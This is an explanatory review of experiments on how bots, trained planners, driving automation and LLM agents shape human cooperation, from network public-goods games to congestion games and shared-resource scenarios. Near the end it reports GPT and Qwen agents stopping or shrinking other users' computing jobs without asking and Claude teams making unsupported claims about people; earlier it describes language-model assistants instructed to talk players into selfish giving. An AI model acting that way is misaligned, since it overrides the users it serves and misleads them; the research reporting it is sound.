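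There were only eight sessions per condition, and the groups started at different levels of cooperation. Groups whose bots cut links to defectors began at 60.4 percent, compared with an average of 68.2 percent across the 48 groups in the main comparison. First-round cooperation had a standard deviation of about 13 points between groups, so an average over eight groups could easily be off by four or five points. Measured from the overall average, the rise to 79.4 percent is 11 points rather than 19. The evidence that the bots raised cooperation above its natural starting level is therefore weaker than the evidence that they prevented its collapse. Different starting levels could not plausibly explain the 43-point gap in the last round between these groups and those without bots.

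### A trained planner that made peace with defectors

Three years later, McKee, Tacchetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind reached what looks like the opposite conclusion in *Scaffolding cooperation in human groups with deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They used the same payoffs and groups of 16, but played 15 rounds. They replaced the bots in the network with a *social planner*, an outside program that had access to every link and every player's last choice and recommended links to add or cut. Players could refuse its recommendations.

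The planner was a neural network trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns to favour those that bring more reward. It trained for up to 50 million rounds with simulated players, whose behaviour the researchers had fitted to data from real groups. Each simulated player's chance of cooperating depended on how many neighbours it had, how many of them cooperated, and what share of them cooperated, the same three quantities as in the 2020 analysis.

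Groups began at 69.5 percent cooperation on average. Cooperation fell to 42.8 percent in 11 groups whose links never changed and to 57.0 percent in 13 groups where the planner recommended random changes. In another 11 groups, a rule modelled on the 2020 bots separated defectors from cooperators and then joined cooperators to each other, and cooperation ended at 61.2 percent. It rose to 77.7 percent in 13 groups with the trained planner.

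The planner nearly always recommended linking two cooperators and cutting a link between two defectors. For pairs of one cooperator and one defector, it recommended linking 58 percent of those that were unlinked and cutting the link in 50 percent of those that were linked. It recommended more of these mixed links in the early rounds and protected cooperators more towards the end. This produced a dense core made up almost entirely of cooperators, with most of the defectors around the edge, each with a few links, nearly all to cooperators.

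McKee and colleagues tested several explanations for the trained planner's success. To check whether it depended on something obscure in the neural network, they wrote a simple substitute that used only the two players' choices and the round number. The substitute recommended cutting a link between a cooperator and a defector 4.8 percent of the time in the first round and 72.2 percent in the last. It worked about as well as the planner in 14 new groups. The planner also produced unusually dense networks of players, but density was not the cause of its success. Cooperation declined when another program produced similar density without regard to who cooperated, and it collapsed when a third made the network as dense as possible.

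The contrast with 2020 is probably smaller than the word "conciliatory" suggests. The bots that introduced people to cooperators never cut links, whereas the planner gave defectors cooperative neighbours and also cut their links to other defectors. This left them in small, cooperative neighbourhoods, which favour cooperation in the 2020 estimates. The planner also placed defectors more carefully. If Eli cooperates and so do nine of his ten neighbours, he earns 40 cents a round, and the one defector costs him only 5 cents.

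The planner could also recommend changes to far more pairs. It could do so for every pair of players in every round, which adds up to 23,400 opportunities across the 13 groups. In the 2020 sessions, only about 16 percent of pairs could change in a round, even with bots. The simple substitute shows that a planner doesn't need to analyse the whole network, but nobody has tested whether the approach works when the planner can reach only a few pairs at a time. If defectors connect to a cooperator faster than anyone can adjust the cooperator's other connections, the outcome may be closer to that of the failed bots.

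Neither study establishes why defectors start cooperating. In the 2020 study, cooperators came to earn more than defectors, which could explain why others joined them. Under the planner, defectors on average always earned at least as much as cooperators, yet many people cooperated. McKee and colleagues suggest that a preference for fairness or a wish to conform may explain this. Their version of the separating rule also ended 18 points below the 2020 bots that cut links. Their games were half as long, drew on a different pool of participants and had no bots handing out 10 cents a round, and any of these differences might have contributed to the gap.

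The policies would have been hard to rank from their rules alone. Introducing defectors to cooperators sounds helpful but failed, while a similar policy that also cut some links at the right times succeeded. A model of how people respond to their neighbours was a much better guide. McKee and colleagues trained the planner entirely on simulated players, and it then raised cooperation among real ones. This was a successful prediction from observed groups, although they tested it only on new groups playing the same game.

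### Persuading people to give more or less

Programs can also try to change people's minds directly. In *AI Persuasive Framing in Collective Dilemmas*, Møller, Galdeman and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,283 people to play a *collective-risk game* in groups of five. In each of five rounds, every player received 10 tokens and decided how many to give. If the group gave at least 30, everyone kept the rest of their tokens. If not, there was an 80 percent chance that a fictional flood wiped out everyone's tokens for that round.

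In the groups with AI assistants, players first chose an amount, chatted with a language model for at least 30 seconds, and then made their final choice. Some assistants had instructions to encourage larger contributions and others smaller ones. Half of each kind also adapted their arguments to the player's score on a questionnaire about sharing with others.

| Assistant | Average contribution (tokens) | Rounds out of five in which the group met its target |
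|---|---|---|
| None | 6.30 | 3.75 |
| Cooperative, general | 6.62 | 4.29 |
| Cooperative, personalised | 6.57 | 4.20 |
| Selfish, general | 5.62 | 2.54 |
| Selfish, personalised | 5.41 | 2.04 |

Persuasion towards cooperation worked mainly in the first round and then faded. Persuasion towards selfishness had a larger effect, which lasted throughout the game.

The selfish assistants typically asked players to cut their contribution by two or three tokens, while the cooperative ones asked for about one more, so the results don't show that people are easier to corrupt than to improve. Groups without an assistant also met the target three times out of four, which left them more room to get worse. In all four conditions, a difference of one token in the average contribution went with a difference of 1.7 to 1.9 rounds in which the group met its target, so a given change in contributions had about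 the same effect in either direction. The asymmetry lies in how far the assistants moved individuals, and a fair comparison would need assistants that asked for changes of equal size.

The difference in how long the effects lasted is harder to dismiss, and the rules of the game may help explain it. Tokens above the target are wasted, so players who see a group total of 35 have a reason to give less next time. A shortfall, however, can lead to further shortfalls. A player who expects the other four to give 23 tokens does better to give the missing seven and keep three, since giving nothing would leave only a 20 percent chance of keeping ten. A player who expects them to give 20 would have to give all ten tokens to fill the gap, so giving nothing is better. A group that has become pessimistic can therefore stay below the target even if everyone acts sensibly. The experiment didn't test this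 explanation, and five rounds are too few to show whether the groups would eventually have recovered.

### When it matters that a partner is an AI

In most of the 2020 sessions, people didn't know they were playing with bots. Shirado and Christakis ran eight more sessions in which players could see which neighbours were bots and which suggestions came from them, and the bots that cut links to defectors still raised cooperation. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation*, Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut (2026) tested whether the label affects cooperation. They put 236 people in groups of three people and one bot, which they presented as either a human or an AI. In each of ten rounds, players received 100 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pot, which the researchers multiplied by 1.5 and divided equally.

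Contributions in the two conditions differed by less than half a token, and the statistical test ruled out a difference of more than five tokens. People's giving depended on what they and the rest of the group had given in the previous round. Whether the bot gave everything, gave nothing or matched the average had no detectable effect on how well groups did, although Mutzner and colleagues had predicted that a free-riding bot would lower contributions.

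They trace this to the players' screen, which showed only the group's total, so nobody could tell what the bot had done. Players also could not withhold money from the AI without withholding it from two humans.

Labeling bots has more effect when people can treat them differently from humans. In *Reputation-based reciprocity in human–bot and human–human networks*, Harrell and Traeger (2025) placed 2,192 people in chains of four, each made up of two people and two bots. Each member gave tokens to the next after seeing how generous the recipient had been. Only some of the people knew that their chain included bots. They gave about half a token less out of ten than those who didn't know, and almost all of the reduction came from people whose recipient was a bot.

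People can cooperate less merely because others might use AI. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an experiment in which every group member was human and the players of interest could not use AI themselves. When these players learned that others in their group might consult it, they gave 7.39 of their 20 tokens to the public good instead of 9.53. Atella-Suri and Kube had expected this fall. They had expected effort to rise in a coordination game where the least effort by any member set everyone's reward, because AI advice might help people see the best equilibrium, but it fell from 12.62 to 10.4 hours out of 20. Each game was played only once, with no chance to observe what the others did, whereas the players in the label study could adjust to the group's behaviour for ten rounds.

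The effect of a label can also persist after people stop interacting with the machine. In two experiments by Harrell and Traeger, 4,171 people played in pairs, first with a programmed partner described as either a bot or a human, and then with a real person. In the first experiment, the bot label roughly halved the odds of cooperating with the real person, whichever strategy the program had followed.

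## How automated help changes turn-taking between people

The bots in the cooperation experiments were partners or advisers, but an algorithm can also take over part of a person's own action, as when a car brakes or steers for its driver. Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023), in *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, tested how such help affects whether people take turns giving way. Automatic braking made people yield more often. Automatic steering prevented crashes and saved time, but it ended turn-taking completely.

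### Two drivers on one road

The experiment used the *chicken game*, in which two drivers head towards each other on a single-lane road. Each can go straight or swerve. Let b be the value of driving the whole road unobstructed and c the amount a driver loses by swerving. A driver who swerves gets b − c, whatever the other does. A driver who goes straight gets b if the other swerves, and nothing if they crash.

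Now suppose that both cars steer themselves off the road at the last moment. Two drivers who go straight no longer crash, and each gets b − c*, where c* is the cost of the automatic swerve. The table shows one driver's payoffs when b = 10, c = 4 and c* = 3.

| Your choice | The other goes straight | The other swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight, no assistance | 0 | 10 |
| Go straight, automatic steering | 7 | 10 |
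| Swerve | 6 | 6 |

Without assistance, the best choice is always the opposite of what the other driver does. The game therefore has two equilibria, and each driver prefers the one where the other yields. Drivers who meet repeatedly can resolve this conflict by taking turns. Each then alternates between earning 10 and 6, an average of 8, compared with 6 if both always swerve. Turn-taking is stable because a driver who refuses to yield when it is their turn will crash.

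With automatic steering, each driver does better by going straight, whatever the other does. Going straight earns 7 instead of 6 against a driver who goes straight, and 10 instead of 6 against one who swerves. Both drivers therefore go straight and earn 7 each, which is less than the 8 they could average by taking turns going straight.

Shirado and colleagues call the changed game a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if both cooperated. The changed game meets only the first condition, because drivers who both cooperate by swerving earn 6 each, less than the 7 each they get by both going straight. The two drivers can both average more than 7 only by taking turns.

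In the original game, even a selfish driver has a reason to yield to someone who is clearly going straight. In the changed game, yielding lowers a driver's own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, so yielding makes sense only if the other driver will return the favour.

Drivers who take turns earn b − c/2 on average, so they earn more than they would by both going straight only if c* is more than half of c. If the automatic swerve reduced each driver's payoff by 1 instead of 3, both would earn 9 by going straight, which is more than they could earn under the best arrangement without the technology.

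### What the drivers did

In an experiment by Shirado and colleagues, 300 people drove toy-sized robot cars over the internet from home, watching the road through a camera on the car. Each of the 150 pairs played ten rounds. A driver's bonus for a round started at $1.50 and fell steadily to zero at 30 seconds, and a crash also meant no bonus. Leaving the road cut a car's speed by 75 percent.

In the main experiment, all cars gave a warning when something was close ahead. Some did nothing else. Others also automatically stopped once, swerved, or did both. Half of the pairs could send two fixed messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!", which the other driver saw only while the sender's car was in view. Both drivers in a pair had the same equipment and knew it. Each combination of driving assistance and messaging had 15 pairs.

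Without messages, one driver gave way to the other in 34.6 percent of rounds under manual driving. Automatic braking raised this to 48.6 percent, and automatic steering cut it to 4.7 percent. The next table shows how many rounds belonged to a sequence in which the two drivers took turns.

| Assistance | Without messages | With messages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 24.7% |
| Automatic braking | 7.3% | 32.0% |
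| Automatic steering | 0% | 0% |
| Both | 5.3% | 5.3% |

Automatic braking alone did not reliably increase turn-taking or reduce crashes. It clearly affected one-sided yielding, but the large gains in turn-taking came from the messages. The percentages are based on few pairs. The 5.3 percent for manual driving without messages is eight rounds out of 150, which two or three pairs could have produced. The result for automatic steering is much more reliable, since none of 30 pairs ever took turns.

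To take turns, one driver must first yield early and slowly enough for the other to notice and drive on, and the other must then yield in the next round. Automatic braking slowed people down, which gave them time for the first of these steps. Drivers with automatic steering sped up. In at least 96 percent of cases they had not swerved by the time the warning came, and most then left the swerving to the car.

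Messages helped with the second step, but drivers sent at least one message only 15.3 percent of the time with automatic steering, compared with 42.3 percent with manual driving. Automatically steered cars also passed each other so quickly that many messages never reached the other driver.

### Better paid without taking turns

Drivers with automatic steering reached the goal 2.5 seconds sooner than manual drivers and earned 12.5 cents more per round, although Shirado and colleagues had expected the loss of turn-taking to leave pairs worse off. They earned more even than the pairs who took turns. A last-moment automatic swerve apparently delayed drivers very little, as if c* in the example were closer to 1 than to 3.

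When drivers could send messages, those steering manually earned 55.8 cents a round, 14.7 percent less than the 65.4 cents earned by those with automatic steering. The researchers call this difference a "surcharge" for the chance to reciprocate. Because they assigned the cars at random, the difference doesn't show whether people would choose to give up that much money to keep taking turns. In a survey after the game, people with automatic steering were no less satisfied with the other driver.

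Shirado and colleagues also scored each drive by how much the driver gained and how much they gave the other driver. Purely self-interested drives rose from 13.6 percent with manual driving to 79.3 percent with automatic steering. This can't establish that people's motives changed, because the score counts an automatic swerve as giving the other driver nothing, and driving straight ahead is less selfish when it no longer risks a crash.

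### Incentives or habits

The cars with both systems were meant to separate the effect of the payoffs from the effect of a machine taking over. These cars stopped once, and if the driver kept going, they slowed down by 75 percent and swerved. This left drivers worse off than if they had swerved manually, as if c* were 5 in the example. Two drivers who went straight would then earn 5 each, so once again the best response to a driver going straight was to swerve, and the best arrangement was to take turns.

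One-sided yielding returned to roughly the level seen with automatic braking, at least without messages. But turn-taking stayed at 5.3 percent even when people could send messages, compared with 24.7 percent for manual driving. Shirado and colleagues infer that changed incentives only partly explain this, and that automatic steering also stops people from seeing the road as a shared problem.

The payoffs could still account for much of this. With manual driving, a driver who wrongly expects the other to yield crashes and gets nothing instead of 6. With both systems, the same mistake earns the driver 5 instead of 6. People would still earn more by agreeing on whose turn it is, but they lose much less by failing to agree, so they may not bother.

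In a supplementary experiment, 15 pairs gained automatic steering after the fifth round and 15 others lost it. Those who gained it soon stopped yielding. Those who lost it did not yield significantly more than if they had kept it, and their speed and use of messages did not significantly change either. Automatic steering seems to have left a habit behind, though a slow recovery could easily go undetected with only 15 pairs and five more rounds. People also kept the same partner after five rounds of driving at each other, so the results could reflect either a lasting change in how people drive or a pattern that each pair had fallen into.

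### Physical cars and virtual cars

*Realism Drives Interpersonal Reciprocity but Yields to AI-Assisted Egocentrism* (Shirado, Shimizu and colleagues, 2025) is a follow-up with 240 people that repeated the game with and without automatic steering, and compared robot cars with virtual copies. The robot-car and virtual-car groups both watched a camera view in a browser and used the same controls. The main difference was that the robot-car group knew the cars were physical objects.

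None of the 60 pairs with automatic steering took turns, whether the cars were physical or virtual and whether or not people could send messages. As in 2023, drivers with automatic steering earned more. One of them wrote afterwards, "I wasn't really concerned about the other driver," while a manual driver wrote, "We took turns staying on the road."

Without automatic steering, the setting changed the results considerably.

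| Manual driving | Rounds ending in a crash | Rounds with turn-taking |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual, no messages | 18.7% | 15.3% |
| Virtual, messages | 22.7% | 17.3% |
| Physical, no messages | 11.3% | 4.7% |
| Physical, messages | 10.7% | 24.7% |

Messages raised turn-taking by 20 points with physical cars and by 2 points with virtual ones. Someone who tested the messages only in the simulator would have concluded they were nearly useless and overestimated how often people crash. The effect of automatic steering was large enough to detect in either setting.

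### Deciding before the drive

Other research suggests that acting through machines can make people more considerate. *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines* (de Melo, Marsella and Gratch, 2019) reports five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, who cooperated more when they programmed an autonomous vehicle than when they drove themselves.

The first experiment, described in Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?*, put 96 Americans in groups of four. When their simulated car stopped, they could turn on the air conditioning for their own comfort or leave it off to help the environment. Half decided in the moment and half programmed the car beforehand. Those who programmed it left the air conditioning off more often, which the researchers attribute to people paying less attention to the immediate reward when they decide in advance.

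In *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition*, Carne reports that the effect remained in later experiments when people could reprogram their cars during the game. People also adjusted their programs to how others had behaved, and the same pattern appeared in an abstract dilemma without cars.

These results are compatible with those from the road. The volunteers who programmed their cars still made the decision themselves, but earlier, and the payoffs from air conditioning stayed the same. Automatic steering changed the payoffs and made the decision to yield unnecessary just when people would otherwise have made it.

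The machine itself may have little effect on how fairly people act. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2022) notes that another of de Melo's studies found people acting more fairly through machines, and also when they stated in advance what they would do in each possible situation. A car that asked its owner for a policy on giving way might therefore preserve some consideration for others, but it would not necessarily produce turn-taking, which requires two people to do different things at the same time. If both owners chose to yield in every odd-numbered round, both cars would swerve in those rounds.

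Fernández Domingos and colleagues ran a version of the collective-risk game in which six players had ten rounds to reach a shared target. If they failed, there was a 90 percent chance that everyone would lose their remaining money. Groups playing for themselves reached the target 8 times out of 12. Groups whose members each picked a ready-made program to play for them succeeded 13 times out of 15, and groups who customised a program succeeded 7 times out of 8. The researchers suggest that delegating works as a commitment, since people can't abandon a program mid-game out of temptation or disappointment with others.

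The samples are so small that a gap at least as large as that between 8 of 12 and 13 of 15 would arise more than one time in three even if delegation made no difference (Fisher's exact test). The researchers then took programs from the successful customised groups and placed them among people who did not know which players were human. Of these mixed groups, 11 of 16 succeeded, about the same rate as people alone, so programs that did well with each other did not visibly help groups of people.

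Delegation can also make people less considerate. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite studies in which people gave less when someone else made the choice for them, and others in which people designed negotiating programs to be more selfish. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines*, a 2026 review, adds that programs may carry out dishonest instructions that a human representative would refuse. Most car owners will not write their cars' rules, though, and de Melo and colleagues acknowledge that manufacturers and governments will also have a say.

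### Supporting a decision or replacing it

Shirado and colleagues suggest that automatic braking and automatic steering had different effects because braking supports a human decision and steering replaces it. After a car brakes automatically, the driver must still decide who goes first, whereas automatic steering leaves the driver nothing to decide. This explanation fits the driving results, but the two systems also had different payoffs and left drivers with different amounts of time, so the experiments don't show that this distinction caused the different effects.

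It is also not a reliable general guide to whether groups will do well. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. Each chip was worth a different amount to each player, so a trade could benefit both sides. In one game a language model could recommend offers, in another it could comment on offers people had drafted, and in a third it could trade on their behalf. Players could always choose to act without it.

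People preferred the adviser (44 percent) to the model that traded for them (19 percent), but only access to the model that traded for them significantly raised the group's total gains. The model proposed better trades in all three games, but people often changed or ignored its proposals when they made the final decision. Zhu and colleagues also found that when someone let the model trade for them, players not using it gained 21.6 percent more.

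The tasks themselves help explain the difference. A trade needs the other side's consent, so a program that seeks gains for its user has to offer something the other person wants. A car can swerve at the last moment without anyone's consent, so its driver can ignore the person in the other car. Both kinds of automation raised earnings, so both would have looked successful in a study that measured only money.

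### What a test of one car would miss

A simple safety test would send one car towards an obstacle and record whether it got past safely. The drivers in the 2023 experiment did something similar in practice, when they drove alone towards an obstacle. Automatic steering would rightly pass such a test, since it reduced crashes between real drivers. But the test would not show that drivers with automatic braking would yield to each other more often, or that drivers with automatic steering would almost stop yielding.

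Counting crashes on a road full of these cars would not reveal it either. In slides for a 2025 talk, *AI-Powered Individualism and Relational AI*, Shirado describes pairs of drivers who do not want to coordinate but whose cars pass each other successfully. A roadside observer would see two cars politely move aside at the same moment.

Testing one car could show how much time a driver loses in a manual swerve and in an automatic one. Putting those times into a payoff table for two drivers would show that yielding stops being worthwhile when swerving is automatic. Shirado and colleagues reasoned this way before their experiment and correctly predicted the drivers' behaviour, but not their earnings. The calculation also doesn't show how often drivers would take turns without automation. Manual drivers of the robot cars took turns in about 5 to 25 percent of rounds, depending on whether they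 could send two short messages.

The effect also depends on what the other car can do, but in these experiments both cars in a pair always had the same capabilities. Suppose only one car steers itself, and both drivers know it. With the payoffs in the first table, the assisted driver still does best by going straight, and so does the other driver, who knows the assisted car will move aside. The unassisted driver earns 10 in every round and the assisted driver earns 7. In a trial with a few equipped cars, those cars would give way every time they met an ordinary one, but this one-sided yielding would disappear once every car had the system.

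## How similar agents crowd or waste a shared resource

The drivers in those experiments met one other car at a time. When many people need the same road, server or calendar, each often does better by doing something different from most of the others, but agents built on the same model tend to make the same choice. Groups of such agents have crowded one of two identical roads for 100 simulated days, and have left a working server idle while jobs expired.

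### Fifty drivers and two roads

In a *congestion game*, each option gets worse as more people choose it. Suppose 50 drivers commute every morning by road A or road B. Road A takes 10 + 2x minutes when x drivers use it, and road B takes 30 + 2y minutes when y drivers use it. If 30 drivers take A and 20 take B, everyone needs 70 minutes. This is an equilibrium, since a driver who switched roads would need 72. It is also nearly the best the group can do, because the lowest possible average is about 69.5 minutes, reached by moving two or three drivers from A to B.

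Suppose that a traffic service tells all fifty drivers to take A. If they all do, each needs 110 minutes. If they all avoid A because they expect the others to take it, each needs 130 minutes, while a single driver who took A anyway would need only 12. Predicting what the others will do doesn't help a driver if the other 49 reason the same way.

The drivers can avoid this without a plan if their choices vary. If each independently took A with a probability of 60 percent, the average journey would last about 71 minutes.

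### A warning that kept a road empty

In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) put 50 AI agents in a simpler version of this game. Each agent was a separate call to GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model. The two roads were identical, and each took about 20 minutes when nearly empty, 60 when half the agents used it and 100 when all of them did. Every day, each agent saw which roads it had taken over the previous five days and how long each trip took. In three of the four conditions, it also received a traffic message sent to the whole group. The table gives the median over ten 60-day runs.

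| Daily message | Average travel time | What the group did |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 minutes | Nearly every agent changed roads every day |
| Yesterday's time on each road | 71 minutes | The split swung less widely |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 minutes | The split stayed close to even |
| The tip and a warning | 95 minutes | About 96 percent of agents used the same road |

The one-sentence warning told agents that many drivers would probably see the same tip and switch to that road, which might then become congested.

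Suppose that 47 agents took the first road yesterday and three took the second. Today's tip names the second road, and the warning suggests that a crowd is heading there. An agent that believes the warning takes the first road. Nearly all the agents do the same, so the warning itself keeps the second road nearly empty, and the next day's message is identical.

This is not an equilibrium, because any agent on the crowded road could cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 by switching alone. Even after Ezaki and his co-authors continued the ten runs to day 100, no group had corrected the mistake. In groups of 20, the few agents that happened to take the quick road nearly always went back to the slow one the next day.

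The researchers coded the reasons that agents gave in one run, and 89 percent mentioned other drivers switching or crowding a road. These reasons may not reflect what produced the agents' choices. The instructions also told every agent to consider how other drivers might respond, which may have encouraged this kind of reasoning.

The agents could switch roads together without any shared message, just by reacting to similar experiences in the same way. In one run with no broadcast, all 29 agents on the slower road left it on the same day, while only 2 of the 21 on the other road switched to it, so a split of 29 to 21 became 2 to 48.

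### Other models and partial warnings

The warning also lengthened journeys with other models, but by much less. It added about 3 minutes to the average journey with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 minutes with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash. Both models already tended to avoid the recommended road when they received only the tip, and neither settled permanently on one road.

Allowing the original model to reason before answering cut its average journey time under the warning from 91.5 minutes to between 70 and 75. But reasoning did not always help. GPT-6 Luna, a newer OpenAI model, got stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting even when it received only the tip, and its journeys averaged 92 minutes. It never got stuck without reasoning. The tip had produced the best result of the four with the older model, so testing it only on that model would have given a badly wrong prediction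 for the newer one.

Warning only some of the agents could improve the outcome. In groups of 20, journeys averaged 71 minutes when every agent received yesterday's travel times, 65 minutes when five agents received the warning instead, and 95 minutes when all 20 did. Agents that saw the travel times chose the emptier road about 70 percent of the time, while warned agents chose it about 4 percent of the time. If about 30 percent of the group is warned, roughly half the group ends up on each road.

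### People on the same roads

The same researchers recruited 240 people to play in twelve groups of 20. Six groups received the previous day's travel times, and the other six received the tip and the warning. Both sets of groups averaged about 62 minutes, the same as 20 people choosing by coin flip would.

The individual players' choices were far from random, though. Some usually took the emptier road and others usually avoided it, and a person's tendency in the first half of the game strongly predicted their tendency in the second. These opposing habits largely offset each other, which may explain the balance, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. The warned agents showed hardly any such variety. In groups of the same size, 98 of 100 agents took the emptier road on fewer than one day in ten, compared with 11 of 120 people.

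Another 240 people then shared the roads with GPT agents in 24 groups, and every group received the tip and the warning. The people knew that some players were AI agents but not how many.

| Agents among 20 players | Average for people | Average for agents | Average for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 61.3 minutes | 61.2 minutes | 61.3 minutes |
| 10 | 57.2 minutes | 66.5 minutes | 61.9 minutes |
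| 15 | 43.5 minutes | 80.2 minutes | 71.0 minutes |

The last row is close to what happens when all 15 agents take one road and all five people take the other, which gives journeys of 80 and 40 minutes. In those groups, people took the emptier road 62 percent of the time in the first few rounds and 95 percent in the last ten, even though people misjudged how many of the players were agents. When a quarter were agents, people guessed 63 percent on average.

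Groups of 15 agents and five people did much better than groups made up only of agents, which averaged about 96 minutes, so group averages alone would have shown the mixture as an improvement. But if people bore the delays of their own agents, those who delegated would have lost almost 37 minutes a day compared with those who drove themselves. The gap was about 9 minutes with ten agents among the 20 players, and there was no gap with five. The cause is somewhat uncertain because the researchers filled the groups with the most people first, so the number of agents was linked to when participants arrived.

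### Idle capacity on a recovered server

The warning about the roads was misleading because the predicted crowd never came. A later study by the same team, *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), tested whether correct information would serve a group better. Each of 16 agents had one job and four rounds to submit it to one of two servers. Server B could process two jobs a round. Server A was down for two rounds and then recovered with room for six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed A as unavailable.

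An agent first had to discover that server A had recovered. To test this fairly, the researchers had a program make the early choices, so that every group reached the third round in the same position. Without instructions explaining that A might recover, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 never tried it in 1,152 decisions. With a 69-word explanation, almost every Haiku agent tried A, but only if the status report gave a separate time for each server's reading and labelled the readings as delayed. When a more compact report gave the same figures, about 1 percent tried A.

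The researchers then showed the agents a record of a job that had succeeded on A. At this stage nine jobs and one round were left. A could take six jobs and B two, so the group could finish eight. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2).

If all nine agents choose A, they complete only six jobs and leave B idle. Each agent has a six in nine chance of success on A, but would be certain to succeed if it alone switched to B. If the agents chose independently, they could complete at most 7.40 jobs on average, by each picking A with a probability of about 74 percent.

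None of the five models tested reached this figure. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent all or nearly all their valid requests to A and completed about six jobs. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite instead sent 68 percent of its requests to the smaller server and completed 4.88 jobs. The agents could not see each other's current choices, so conformity cannot explain the crowding. They had received the same information and responded to it with the same probabilities.

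### Why different numbers helped

The researchers next added a number between 0 and 1 to each agent's information, without explaining what it was for. In one condition, all nine agents in a group received the same number, while in the other, each received a different one. Both conditions used the same 24 numbers equally often, so only the grouping differed.

| Average jobs completed | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
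|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |

Sol appears to have applied a threshold to the number. In a separate test, it never chose B when its number was below 0.7, and chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. So a few agents in each group went to B when agents had different numbers, but the whole group responded together when they shared one. With a shared number, 17 of the 24 Sol groups sent every request to A, as they had without a number, and the other seven sent most of their requests to B and completed between two and four jobs. The total number of requests to A was nearly the same in both conditions (160 and 158 out of 216), so anyone who looked only at how often an individual agent chose each server would have expected the same result from both.

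The trick's effect depended on the model. Haiku still sent every request to A, Luna sent only four of 216 requests elsewhere, and Opus refused to answer a third of the requests that contained a number.

An explicit rule worked better for Haiku. When the rule told agents with numbers below 0.22 to go to B and everyone else to go to A, Sol and Haiku followed it exactly and completed 7.46 jobs. A looser version still told the agents with low numbers to go to B but let the others choose. It raised Haiku's average from 6.00 to 7.33 but lowered Luna's from 6.25 to 5.25 because many of Luna's free agents also went to B.

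Crowding does no harm when there is enough room or time. The Haiku agents all chose A in every variant of the task, but they lost no work when only six jobs were left or when the group had another round.

In this task, the behaviour of single agents predicted the group's results well. The researchers estimated how often agents chose each option from 11 batches of answers, then used these rates to predict the number of jobs completed in a twelfth. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average prediction missed the average result by only 0.056 jobs. But the rates were not stable over time. Before Luna saw the success record, the share of its requests that went to A ranged from 27 to 52 percent between rounds of data collection with identical prompts.

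The same reasoning suggests that a mixture of models could outperform any single model. Suppose six of the nine agents were copies of Haiku and three were copies of Gemini, and each behaved as it did in a group of identical copies. A would then always be full, B would usually receive two or three requests, and the group would complete about 7.7 jobs on average. Nobody has yet tested this, or tried a mixture of models on the two roads.

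### One agent for everyone or one for each

The agents in these games had the same instructions and almost the same information. Personal agents will have different users with different needs, so their demands might be more spread out. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested this in 77 scenarios where users' requests competed for a limited resource. It compared a *coordinator*, one agent that served every user, with teams in which each user had a separate agent. Only some of the teams had agents that could exchange messages.

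In the first environment, between 4 and 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small to cover all their jobs. In the second, four programmers needed their fixes tested and merged before a software release. In the third, urgent patients called a fully booked clinic, which had to move someone's routine appointment to see them. The table shows the two Claude models' results. The first two rows give the value of the completed work as a share of the best possible, and the third gives the share of urgent patients who got an appointment in time, with the displaced patient also getting a new one.

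| Shared resource | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team with messages | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team with messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Release queue | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

In the fourth environment, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip for several users, one of whom had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. Coordinators honoured the request about twice as often as teams with messages.

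Removing the message channel severely hurt performance in two environments. On the computing budget, teams without messages achieved only 7 percent of the best possible value with Opus 5 and 2 percent with Sonnet 5, and the personal assistants rarely honoured the special request. At the clinic, teams without messages did as well as or better than teams with them for four of the five models. Among episodes that both kinds of Opus 5 team completed, teams without messages succeeded 81.0 percent of the time and teams with messages 69.5 percent. The clinic's agents could also share information through patient notes that all of them could read.

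The failures differed between environments. In the computing-budget environment, many agents in large teams did nothing. As teams grew from 4 to 16 agents, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted dropped from 66 to 10 percent. GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without asking, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per episode, while Opus 5 agents never did. Episodes with this interference usually scored higher, so scoring agents on total output would reward behaviour that users would resent.

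At the clinic, agents frequently offered urgent patients a later date or an alternative to an appointment, often for reasons other than a lack of information. When a patient's details arrived over several calls and Opus 5 missed the deadline, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80 percent of cases.

Among the personal assistants, messages about the special request reached the agent that placed the order in at least 94 percent of episodes, but they entered the text it was working from in time for the order in only 47 to 67 percent. In more than half of the Claude teams' episodes, agents also made claims about people that their information did not support.

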